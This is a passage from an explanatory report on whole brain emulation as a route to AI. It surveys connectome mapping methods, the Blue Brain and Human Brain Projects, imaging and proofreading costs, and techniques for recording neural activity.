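# Brain emulation from connectome measurement as a route to capable AI

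## What brain emulation is and why it was proposed as a route to AI

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to create an intelligent computer program by copying a brain. Researchers would preserve the brain, image it finely enough to see how its cells connect, and turn the images into software that reproduces its inner workings as well as its behaviour. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, set out the definitions and plan of work that the field still uses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

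Brains process information mainly through neurons, cells that pass signals to one another. A typical neuron has branching fibres that receive signals (dendrites) and one long fibre that sends them (the axon). Where an axon meets another neuron there is usually a synapse, a tiny gap across which the sending cell releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to respond. When enough input arrives, the receiving cell fires a spike, a pulse of voltage lasting about a millisecond that travels down its own axon to the next synapses. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that link them. This wiring diagram leaves out a good deal, such as how strongly a given synapse acts or how easily a given cell fires.

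Five animals dominate the research. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except for the mouse's synapses, which are an extrapolation.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 5,000–6,200 | (whole body: 0.002 mm³) |
| Fruit fly, adult | 130,000–140,000 | over 50 million | 0.04 mm³ |
| Zebrafish, larva | about 100,000 | no full count yet | 0.08 mm³ |
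| Mouse | 63–70 million | roughly 210–230 billion | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human | 86 billion | 100–1,000 trillion | 1.0–1.4 million mm³ |

The mouse figure comes from applying a density of about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre to the whole brain. That density is close to the count in one well-studied piece of visual cortex, but most mouse neurons are in the cerebellum, where the density may differ, so the figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Larger brains also have more connections per cell. A fly neuron has about 400 synapses on average, while a human neuron has somewhere between 1,000 and 12,000.

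### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where it means reproducing the low-level operations of one machine inside another. A simulation, in their usage, mimics a system's outward results. An emulation mimics the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of description. They also gave a formal version. Let a system have a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and let a function g turn the state into outputs O:

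x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. The simulation is also an emulation if a one-to-one mapping between the states of the two systems turns f into F. Matching outputs are not enough to show emulation, because they may match only through a lucky choice of G.

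Taken strictly, this definition probably rules out brain emulation. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies with slightly different starting states will drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that real brains are noisy but still have meaningful states. A copy whose errors are smaller than that noise would behave as the original might have, which is enough for nearly any conceivable use.

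Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can learn the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely fabricate an answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. This is because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

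The example is a thought experiment, and it is strongest when the goal is to copy a particular person. Someone who only wants a capable machine does not need the details of the diarist's childhood. For them, the distinction matters only if models that match outputs fail in unfamiliar situations and emulations do not. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the diary model to fail in this way, but this is much harder to argue for a model trained on the writing of millions of people.

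### Copying without understanding

The central idea of the 2008 roadmap is that one could copy a brain without knowing how it thinks. On this view, the project needs a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Nobody needs to know why a patch of cortex is arranged as it is. For example, if the brain ties the features of an object together through synchronised rhythms, a correct model of the neurons will produce those rhythms even if the modellers don't understand their purpose.

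Brain emulation as Sandberg and Bostrom describe it still requires some understanding of the brain. Researchers need theories of neurons to know which data to collect, and some grasp of behaviour to tell whether the copy works. Sandberg and Bostrom are betting that understanding the components takes far less work than understanding the mind.

Whole brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level of detail, larger-scale behaviour stops being sensitive to what happens below. Computers have this property, so one can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting their large-scale behaviour requires modelling the small scale too. It is not known whether brains have a usable cut-off of this kind. Experimenters have swayed an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating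 a single neuron, so very small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. This is a reason to doubt models coarser than the neuron, but it leaves open whether an emulation must also track the molecules inside neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if no usable cut-off exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

### How much detail

The roadmap lists eleven levels at which one might model a brain, from coarse to fine. Level 1 is ordinary AI software, with modules that do what brain systems do but without any biological parts. Level 2 keeps the brain's regions and the connections between them but treats each region as a single unit. Level 3 models populations of neurons by their average activity, which loses the timing of individual spikes. Level 4, the spiking neural network, includes those spikes and the changing states of synapses. It usually treats neurons as points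 without shape, so it leaves out any computation that a real neuron does separately in its branches.

Level 5 brings that back with compartment models, which divide each neuron into electrically linked pieces and track the ion channels, currents and voltages in each. Most of the cell's chemistry is still missing at this level. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites, and level 7 adds proteins and gene activity. Levels 8 to 11 add, in order, the structure of protein complexes, their positions in the cell, the movements of single molecules, and quantum effects.

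Modelling the brain in finer detail requires less understanding of how it works but more scanning and computing. A coarse model takes little computing to run, but its builders must already know what the brain's modules compute, which is close to the understanding that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary. A fine model requires only well-known physics and chemistry, but these must be applied to an enormous number of parts, and at level 11 the scanning and computing required may be impossible even in principle.

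In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants thought emulation would require levels 4 to 6. They thought this would take imaging at a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, since the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9. An informal poll of a few invited experts is weak evidence, but nothing has properly replaced it. Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details matter as a central unresolved question.

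Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguished an emulation's level of detail from its degree of success. A "functional" emulation would produce only brain-like activity, such as a recognisable state of sleep or waking. A "species generic" one would show the full range of human behaviour and the full capacity to learn, and an "individual" one would keep most of a particular person's memories and skills. A route to AI needs to meet the species-generic standard but not the individual one, because an emulation that could learn any human job would be valuable even if it resembled nobody in particular.

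For present-day work Zanichelli and colleagues proposed a floor, the "minimal brain emulation", below which a model counts as a simulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report, put the criteria in words. The model must

- cover approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
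- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons;
- run at the timescale on which neurons spike.

The two versions define "whole brain" differently. The full text of the report requires at least 90% of the neurons, while the website requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. We use the 90% threshold here. Counting neurons is a crude measure under either definition, because about 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons in the human brain are in the cerebellum and only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex.

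This minimum corresponds roughly to level 4, the coarsest level that most workshop participants would accept. The website's list omits plasticity, the changes in synapses and neurons through which a brain learns, so a model that could never form a lasting memory might still meet it. Meeting the minimum also doesn't show that a model is accurate, which Zanichelli and colleagues treat as a separate measurement. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons set a much higher standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation, requiring neurons with several compartments, the growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators (chemical signals, such as dopamine, that alter the responses of many neurons) and a virtual body. Schons concluded in October 2025 that no existing brain model was fully accurate biologically.

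### The stages, and how machine learning differs

To emulate a brain, researchers first record neurons in a living animal as it senses and acts. They then preserve the brain, slice it and image the slices, which destroys it. Software traces each neuron through the images, finds the synapses, classifies the cells and estimates the parameters that govern how they behave. Recordings help to determine these parameters, but without recordings the modeller has to work from structure alone, and many parameters stay undetermined. Finally, researchers run the model, preferably with a simulated body and surroundings, and compare it with the animal.

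Someone building AI this way would add a fourth stage, compression, in which they remove detail that turns out not to matter or train a smaller network to reproduce what the emulation does. Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated part of this. They thought early emulations might need finer detail than later ones, because at first nobody would know which elements could be left out.

Direct machine learning sets a model's internal weights by training, without measuring a brain. As Schons describes it, a large language model begins with random weights. It predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats over a huge body of text. The developer chooses the architecture and the objective, whereas the builder of an emulation takes the architecture from an animal and tries to measure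 the other settings. In practice the two approaches overlap, since some brain modellers now use machine learning to fit the settings they cannot measure.

Brain emulation is laborious, but in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom argued that it had a well-defined goal that extrapolations of existing technology could apparently reach, while artificial intelligence had no clear metric of the distance to success. An emulation project could start with a worm and work up through insects, mice and larger mammals to humans. Because a working brain in software can be copied, the economic effects of copyable workers could also be immense.

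That contrast has since reversed. Machine learning now has many tests of progress, and Schons writes that language models have overtaken people on many cognitive tasks. Emulation lacks standardised criteria for success, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The roadmap named AI as a technology that might overtake emulation. Emulations could still be copied, but so can any trained network, so copyability no longer favours emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a newer motive, that an AI with an architecture like our own might be easier to align with human values. They present this as a hope some people have and give no evidence for it.

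### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two large European programmes made brain simulation famous, both led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. One of them, the Blue Brain Project, began in 2005 with rodent brains. By 2009 Markram was talking about simulating a human brain, and Scientific American quoted him as saying "we can do it in 10 years".

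Blue Brain's best-known result, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), was a model of about 31,000 neurons in 0.29 cubic millimetres of young rat cortex. A later version reached 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The neurons were detailed compartment models, but nobody had traced the wiring. Instead, software placed artificial neurons at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close together, and pruned the connections until the totals matched experimental averages. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this produces a brain that is only statistically realistic. Zanichelli and colleagues add that quite different settings can produce similar activity, so a match with recordings does not show that the mechanism is right.

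Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. The project's website lists around 300 papers and over 18 million lines of code, and describes the mission as complete because the main algorithms for building "biologically faithful digital copies of the brain" now exist. But *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, also from the project, explains that the models capture average information and do not copy any specific brain. Even with detailed neurons, they count as simulations under the 2025 criteria because they have no measured connectome.

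When the Human Brain Project started in 2013, European funders promised it €1 billion, and Markram claimed it could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the leadership cut much of the research on cognition in 2014, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. The next year, the board voted to disband the three-person executive committee, which included Markram. The project ultimately received €607 million and did not simulate a human brain.

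The Human Brain Project produced a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions, a shared research platform called EBRAINS, and personalised brain models, which a 356-patient trial is testing as a guide for epilepsy surgery. The project's *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) counts over 2,500 publications. Independent experts reviewing the project for the European Commission judged its decade of work strongly positive, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, though EBRAINS is not a neutral source because the project created it. But Frégnac, a member of the project, told *Nature*, in an article reprinted by *Scientific American*, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

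These failures are a good reason to distrust ten-year promises, but they are weaker evidence against the 2008 idea because neither project had a scanned mammalian brain to copy. As of the 2025 report, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimetre.

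## Mapping every synapse in a brain

A connectome is hard to make because axons are very thin and very long. Some run from the top of the brain to the lower spinal cord. Zanichelli and colleagues write that researchers generally need one voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) every 10 to 20 nanometres to follow them. At 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre of brain contains 10^15 voxels, and an axon that crosses it passes through 100,000 of them. If researchers lose the axon partway, they miss every synapse beyond that point or assign those synapses to the wrong cell.

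### Fixing, slicing and imaging

Electron microscopy, which images thin layers of tissue with a beam of electrons, has produced every complete connectome so far. Researchers first pump a fixative through the animal's blood vessels as they kill it, which sets the brain's structure before it can decay but alters the spaces between cells. They then remove the brain and stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium to make the cell membranes visible. The stain has to soak in evenly. Pieces a millimetre thick stain well, and newer recipes can stain a whole mouse brain, as Collins, Huffman and Koene report in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2025). Technicians would have to cut anything much larger into slabs before staining it, and smooth cuts get harder as the brain gets bigger.

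Researchers can turn a block of stained tissue into a stack of images in two ways. In serial sectioning, a diamond knife cuts slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and a machine collects them on tape for the microscope. Researchers can keep these slices and image them again, but slices fold, warp, tear and go missing. In block-face imaging, the microscope photographs the surface of the block, a knife or an ion beam removes a thin layer, and the cycle repeats. This keeps the images better aligned, and an ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, but the beam destroys each layer it removes. A wide block may also wear away unevenly.

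An automated system called GridTape can collect over 4,000 brain slices a day, each about a square millimetre in area. Collins and colleagues calculate that one such machine would take 8.6 years just to slice a mouse brain, though wider knives would make this much faster.

The fastest scanning electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan in parallel. They can record 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the sustained rate at 100 to 200 million voxels per second, including sample changes and downtime. An advanced instrument costs $0.5 million to $10 million to set up, and about as much again to maintain for three to five years.

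Software then aligns each image with its neighbours. Misalignment is a leading cause of later tracing errors, and the best methods have cut it to 0.06% of image pairs. Even at that rate, an axon that runs for one millimetre straight through layers 20 nanometres thick would cross about 30 misalignments, because it appears in 50,000 images.

### Tracing and proofreading

The next step, segmentation, assigns each voxel to a cell. A widely used program, the flood-filling network, starts from one voxel and spreads outwards, predicting at each step whether the neighbouring voxels are part of the same object. It can make split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join two neurons into one, so that each appears to have the other's connections.

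People find and fix these errors by hand, and this proofreading is the slowest and most expensive part of the work. The MICrONS Consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Correcting the local part of one pyramidal neuron's axon in this sample takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. The average neuron takes less time because pyramidal neurons are among the hardest cells to trace, but by 2025 proofreaders had finished only about 1,700 of the sample's roughly 100,000 neurons.

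A "complete" connectome therefore still contains errors. Checking an entire segmentation is intractable at this scale, according to *Autoproof* (2025), a paper on automated proofreading, so teams correct the largest and most important pieces until a target share of the synapses belongs to neurons they can identify. The remaining synapses are on orphaned fragments. Someone building an emulation can often get approximately every neuron from such a map, but should not expect every synapse.

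The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen sharply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, from preparing the tissue to the last correction, while recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron.

### Expansion microscopy and LICONN

Light microscopes are cheap and common, but ordinary ones can't resolve details finer than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy works around this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers grow a gel through the fixed tissue, anchor its proteins to the gel, loosen whatever else holds the tissue together, and add water. The gel swells and carries the proteins apart, ideally by the same factor in every direction.

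Until recently nobody had done this well enough to trace every neuron in a sample. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, did so with a method called LICONN. They gave mice a fixative containing acrylamide, an ingredient of the gel, then sliced the brains and used epoxides to bind a wide range of proteins to the gel. This gel swelled the tissue about fourfold. A stiffer gel then held it at that size while they formed another swellable gel inside it, which brought the total expansion to about sixteenfold. They also added a dye that sticks to nearly all proteins. Their microscope resolved about 280 nanometres across and 730 in depth, equivalent to about 20 and 50 nanometres in the brain before expansion.

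To test whether people could follow axons in these images, Tavakoli and colleagues used mice in which a few scattered neurons made a fluorescent protein that showed the true paths of their axons. Two people who could not see the fluorescence traced 37 stretches of axon, 0.88 millimetres in all, and made one error. In a similar test on dendrites, they found 259 of 289 spines, the small protrusions that receive most excitatory synapses. A flood-filling network, tested on 99 stretches of axon and dendrite, made 413 splits and no merges. A program that joins fragments then cut the splits to 31 without merging any axons or dendrites, though it attached some spines incorrectly. Tavakoli and colleagues consider this result comparable to the best from electron microscopy.

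One wrong turn in 0.88 millimetres is too small a sample to give a reliable error rate, but a rate near that would be a serious problem. Tavakoli and colleagues found 342 millimetres of axon in 0.000084 cubic millimetres of proofread hippocampus. At that density, a cubic millimetre contains about four kilometres of axon, so one error per millimetre would mean about four million errors.

Electron microscopes still give sharper pictures than LICONN. The large mammalian datasets have voxels of 4 × 4 × 33 or 4 × 4 × 40 nanometres, while LICONN's largest has voxels of about 10 × 10 × 26. LICONN also records only 17 million voxels per second, roughly a tenth of the rate of a 91-beam electron microscope, but each of its voxels covers more tissue, so the gap in imaging speed is smaller. It imaged 0.00095 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that rate, its standard light microscope would image a cubic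 millimetre in about 285 days, similar to the 326 days that a 61-beam electron microscope costing about $4 million took for a cubic millimetre of human cortex. The LICONN estimate is somewhat optimistic, since 6.5 hours of imaging leave little time for anything to break.

The larger advantage of expansion is that it can show molecules. Electron microscopy shows the shape of a synapse, from which experts can often infer its type, but not which receptors or other proteins are there. Tavakoli and colleagues used antibodies that bind to particular proteins to label excitatory and inhibitory synapses in the same images they used for tracing. They then trained a network to predict two of these proteins from the general protein stain alone. It detected excitatory synapses with an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. Labels like these could supply some of the information missing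 from a wiring diagram. LICONN also showed gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells that are hard to map at scale with electron microscopy. The ones it showed were between astrocytes, a type of support cell, not between neurons.

Expansion has no track record with large samples. LICONN's largest was about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Gels can tear or swell unevenly, and a human brain expanded 24-fold would be over 3.5 metres long. Researchers would have to cut it up, before or after expansion, without losing the axons at each cut. Collins and colleagues write that no proper method for this exists yet.

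### Using AI to correct AI

Most of the recent progress in proofreading has come from software that catches errors made by other software. PATHFINDER, developed by Google Research with outside partners, first cuts the images into short pieces of neuron and generates many possible ways to join them. A separate network with a wider field of view then checks whether each candidate looks like a plausible neuron. Human proofreaders do something similar. For example, an axon that suddenly turns into a dendrite is almost certainly two neurons joined by mistake.

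The developers tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in a volume of mouse cortex, and it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method. They calculated that proofreaders could work up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain had assumed. The test used high-quality images made with a multi-beam microscope and an ion beam, and Zanichelli and colleagues caution that the result still has to be confirmed on other datasets and with other imaging methods. The 84-fold figure is also an upper limit based on a small piece of one brain region.

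In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (April 2026) described an attempt to improve PATHFINDER with artificial training data. They trained a generative model, MoGen, on 1,795 mouse axons that people had already checked. MoGen learned to turn a random cloud of points into a realistic piece of neuron, which human experts could not tell from a real one. When synthetic shapes made up 10% of PATHFINDER's training data, errors on held-out mouse axons fell by 4.4%, mainly because PATHFINDER made fewer merge errors.

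A 4.4% reduction in errors is small, but Januszewski and Rieger estimate that it would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, the whole brain would take about 3,600 person-years. A team of about 360 people could do that in a decade, which would be expensive but no longer unrealistic.

### Giving each neuron a barcode

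Another approach is to mark the neurons so that tracing errors matter less. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation in California, is developing a method called PRISM in which each neuron makes its own random combination of marker proteins. If two fragments on either side of a gap carry the same combination, they probably belong to the same cell. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) explains the design. Researchers deliver the genes for the markers to living neurons, expand the tissue after death, and stain it repeatedly to read a few markers at a time. With 18 markers, each either present or absent, there are 2^18 = 262,144 possible combinations.

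A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so on average about 270 would share each barcode. This should cause little confusion, because two cells with the same barcode will usually lie far apart. For a human brain with 25 markers per cell, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million of 80 billion neurons would share a barcode with a cell they connect to.

E11 Bio (2025) released the full method in October, with a pilot in mouse hippocampus that improved tracing and matched fragments across gaps. The main difficulty is getting markers into every neuron, and evenly along its whole length. The viruses that carry the genes reach only 5–20% of brain cells when injected into the blood, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Barcoding also has to happen while the brain is alive, so a human donor would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death. This makes the method much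 easier to imagine in mice.

### What researchers have mapped

The first connectome, the worm's, was published in 1986. It took 16 years of manual work and combined parts of several animals. Researchers have since mapped ten more worms. Progress on the fruit fly was slow until segmentation software improved. A 2020 map covered half of a female fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons. FlyWire, published in 2024, is a wiring diagram of a whole adult female brain, based on 21 million images taken by neuroscientist Davi Bock's laboratory.

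On 3 September 2026 Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Google and others published a map of the complete central nervous system of a male fly. The map took a decade and contains over 166,000 neurons, more than any earlier brain map, and 125 million synaptic connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Human experts proofread it. The brain and nerve cord come from a single animal, with no seam between them (Janelia Research Campus, *Male CNS Connectome*). A modeller can therefore follow a signal from the eye through the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles, which isn't possible with FlyWire's map because it covers only the brain. A complete female brain and nerve cord is also available, so researchers can start to separate what all flies share from what differs by sex or by individual.

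Vertebrate brain maps are close behind. Several teams have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish at synaptic resolution. Januszewski and Jain describe a fully proofread map as upcoming. Google and its partners have released an early version of a dataset that combines one fish's wiring with its recorded activity.

The largest mammalian brain samples mapped at this level of detail are still about one cubic millimetre. Besides the MICrONS sample, there is one from human temporal cortex, which is less than a millionth of a human brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, of which proofreaders had checked only about 100 by 2025. Current mouse projects aim for about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% of the brain, and Google has begun work on one such section. As of early December 2026, nobody had announced a complete mouse connectome.

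The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Bock now plans to build an imaging service for smaller projects that compare different samples, and does not want another "Mount Everest" to climb. This is a sensible use of the technology for biology, but it doesn't bring a mammalian emulation much closer.

### What a mouse brain would cost

An often-repeated estimate is that imaging a mouse brain would take 80 microscope-years, or about four years of non-stop work for twenty 91-beam microscopes. This is a fairly optimistic projection by Zanichelli and colleagues, who assume 500 cubic millimetres of tissue, 10-nanometre voxels and a rate of 200 million voxels per second per microscope. Collins and colleagues get 438 microscope-years, based on the speed of the 61-beam microscope that imaged the human sample. Their figure is 5.5 times higher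 because the human sample had finer voxels, 1.9 times as many per unit of tissue, and the older microscope averaged about 67 million voxels per second, a third of the rate Zanichelli and colleagues assume.

The best-known budget for mapping a mouse connectome by electron microscopy comes from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. In Payne's breakdown, imaging would cost $300 million over five years, alignment and segmentation $800 million over two years, and proofreading $7–21 billion, for a total of $8–22 billion. Payne puts proofreading at more than 95% of the cost, but by these figures it is between 86% and 95%.

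PATHFINDER changes the cost estimate more than any faster microscope could. If it made proofreading 84 times cheaper, the Wellcome figure would fall to between $83 million and $250 million. The MoGen result implies 3,600 person-years of proofreading, which would cost about $70 million if proofreaders earn $10 an hour and work 2,000 hours a year. These two estimates are not independent, because both rely on the same software and nearly the same test data. Still, they suggest that a mouse connectome would now cost roughly $1 billion, mostly for computing and imaging. Collins and colleagues estimate at least several hundred million dollars, provided that someone fully automates tracing.

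Payne, who is more optimistic, predicted in December 2024 that E11 Bio's methods could cut the total cost a hundredfold within five years, to perhaps $80–220 million. Later brains might cost as little as $10 million each. E11 Bio was looking for partners at the time. Its plan relied on imaging about ten times as much tissue each year as the year before, or about a hundred thousand times as much after five years. That would be extraordinarily fast for a method that needs new chemistry as well as more microscopes.

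Even storage costs are very uncertain. Collins and colleagues estimate that storing the raw images of a mouse brain would cost about $940,000, assuming 18-nanometre voxels and plain hard disks. Payne estimates over $1 billion for cloud storage. Finer voxels with two bytes each would explain a factor of about twelve in the gap, and most of the rest presumably comes from renting a service instead of buying disks. Compression would reduce either cost. One recent method shrank images 128-fold without making segmentation noticeably worse.

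### Scanning a human brain

A human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres contains 1.2 × 10^21 voxels measuring 10 nanometres on each side. The table gives the imaging time for each method and the price of enough microscopes to finish in ten years. Most of the speeds and prices come from Collins and colleagues. The row for the 91-beam microscope combines Zanichelli and colleagues' rate with the price of the 61-beam model, and the LICONN row assumes $300,000 per microscope. The methods use different voxel sizes, so their images would not be equally sharp.

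| Method | Basis for speed | Mouse (microscope-years) | Human (microscope-years) | Microscopes for a ten-year human scan | Purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-section electron microscope | measured on 1 mm³ | 1,500 | 3.6 million | 360,000 | $90 billion |
| 61-beam electron microscope | measured on 1 mm³ | 438 | 1.05 million | 105,000 | $420 billion |
| 91-beam electron microscope | projected | 80 | 190,000 | 19,000 | $76 billion |
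| Beam-deflection electron microscope | projected | 140 | 333,000 | 33,000 | $17 billion |
| LICONN | measured on 0.001 mm³ | 390 | 940,000 | 94,000 | $28 billion |
| Light-sheet microscope, 24-fold expansion | hypothetical | 155 | 373,000 | 37,000 | $3.9 billion |
| Lattice light-sheet microscope, 4.5-fold expansion | hypothetical | 4.7 | 11,400 | 1,100 | $0.34 billion |

The beam-deflection design is the cheapest of the electron microscopes. It steers its beam across nine tiles before the stage moves, which saves most of the time older machines spend repositioning the sample. The estimate of 33,000 machines for this design is close to the 30,000 that Zanichelli and colleagues cite for scanning a human brain within a decade. These prices exclude staff, buildings, maintenance and replacements.

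The last row is by far the most attractive but also the least secure. It is based on an experiment in which researchers expanded a mouse olfactory bulb twofold and imaged it in ten days with a thin sheet of light, dissolving each layer of gel once imaged to expose the next. At twofold expansion, they could follow axons but missed some dendrites and synapses. Collins and colleagues assume that 4.5-fold expansion would fix this and that labels would stay bright enough to keep the same imaging speed. They acknowledge that nobody has yet combined these methods. Huffman, one of the three, works at E11 Bio, which has a stake in expansion microscopy.

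Slicing is a physical bottleneck, as is imaging. Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 wide-blade slicing machines would need over 11 years to cut a human brain for electron microscopy. The raw images would take up 2–2.8 zettabytes at 10 nanometres, compared with roughly 16 zettabytes of storage in the whole world in 2025. Compressing them 128-fold would reduce this to around 20 exabytes, which the largest data-centre operators could store. Transmission also looks manageable, since streaming the scan in one year would take about 600 terabits per second before compression, less than the raw output of the detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

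Mapping a human brain would require almost fully automatic proofreading. Humans have about 1,200 times as many neurons as mice, so the 3,600 person-years of proofreading for a mouse would become more than four million, even if human neurons are no harder to trace. At $10 an hour, that is nearly $90 billion. The zebrafish price of $100 per neuron, which covers the whole process, would give $8.6 trillion. Tracing software is improving quickly and could make most of this labour unnecessary, so neither figure is a forecast. Better software won't remove the need for more slicing, staining and imaging machines for every extra cubic millimetre.

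Building AI this way would take only one good scan, because the resulting program can be copied. A government or large company could therefore conceivably spend tens of billions of dollars on it. But the scan destroys the brain, so a team would have to start again with a different donor if its chemistry failed in one region or it later found that it needed another protein label. Collins and colleagues think a human connectome by expansion microscopy might be feasible in about 25–50 years, though they call even that highly uncertain. They recommend exploring X-ray imaging, which works on much thicker pieces of tissue, before anyone invests enormous sums in a human scan.

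## Recording neural activity and learning models from it

Researchers have to record neural activity from a living animal to fill in what a wiring map leaves out. They also hold back some of the recordings to test the finished model.

### Ways to record a brain

Electrodes detect voltage changes in the fluid around neurons. A modern probe is a strip of silicon about as thin as a hair, with hundreds of metal contacts along its length. It samples the voltage tens of thousands of times a second, and software assigns each spike to a neuron by the spike's shape and which contacts picked it up. This gives the exact timing of every spike, and a probe can stay in place for months. But it detects only cells within roughly a tenth of a millimetre, and inserting it damages tissue, so researchers can't fill a brain with probes. Zanichelli and colleagues put the current limit at several thousand neurons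 at once, up from a few hundred in 2008.

Calcium imaging records far more cells at once. Researchers add a gene that makes neurons produce a protein, usually a version of GCaMP, that glows under laser light when it binds calcium. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, so active cells brighten. A microscope can return to the same cells for weeks. However, the glow takes from a few tenths of a second to more than a second to fade, so spikes in quick succession merge into one flash, and researchers have to estimate the spikes from the brightness.

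Voltage imaging avoids this problem by using indicators whose brightness follows the cell's voltage directly, so single spikes are visible. Because a spike lasts only about a millisecond, the camera has to take hundreds of frames a second, and each frame collects very little light. Stronger illumination helps but wears out the indicator faster, which usually limits a recording to minutes.

None of these methods can cover a human brain, so most human studies rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). When brain tissue becomes active, extra oxygenated blood flows to it over the next few seconds, and the scanner detects the change in the blood's magnetic properties. As UCSF Magazine's *Building a silicon brain* explains, fMRI measures oxygen use rather than neural activity, and it combines the signal from hundreds of thousands of neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the weak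 magnetic fields that large groups of neurons produce when they act together. It is fast but poor at locating the source of those fields.

| Method | Largest reach so far | Timing | Typical length of a recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | several thousand neurons | under a millisecond | hours at a time, over months |
| Calcium imaging | about a million mouse neurons | tenths of a second to seconds | hours at a time, over weeks |
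| Voltage imaging | tens of thousands of neurons | about a millisecond | minutes |
| fMRI | whole human brain, no single neurons | seconds | an hour or two at a time, over years |
| MEG | whole human brain, no single neurons | about a millisecond | an hour or two at a time, over years |

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that single-cell recordings now contain about a hundred times as much data as in 2008, counting both the number of neurons and the sampling rate. But nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm.

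### Why coverage falls as brains grow

The best recordings cover about half of the worm's 300 or so neurons. Neighbouring neurons are hard to tell apart because they are tightly packed and the animal bends as it moves. Recordings in larval zebrafish cover about 80% of neurons, the best for any vertebrate, because the larva is transparent. Calcium imaging in mice has reached about a million neurons in the cortex, roughly 1.5% of the brain's total. At that scale the microscope can image each cell only about twice a second.

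Mammalian brains are harder to image because their membranes and fats scatter light, so a beam loses focus as it goes deeper. The standard remedy is two-photon microscopy, which uses infrared light that scatters less and makes the indicator glow only where the beam is most intense. Of the laser power P delivered at the surface, about P × e^(−z/ℓ) reaches the focus at depth z, where ℓ is roughly 0.2 millimetres in mouse cortex. To keep the signal constant, the operator has to raise the surface power by a factor of e^(z/ℓ), which is about 150 at a depth of one millimetre and 22,000 at two. A mouse's cortex is about a millimetre thick, and most of the brain lies below it.

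Nearly all of this power becomes heat, and a few hundred milliwatts of continuous laser light can damage the tissue. Heating also limits how many neurons researchers can record at once, since each cell needs its own share of the light. Three-photon microscopes reach somewhat deeper but need intense pulses, which makes them slower. Researchers can insert a thin lens to see deeper structures, but this destroys the tissue in its path.

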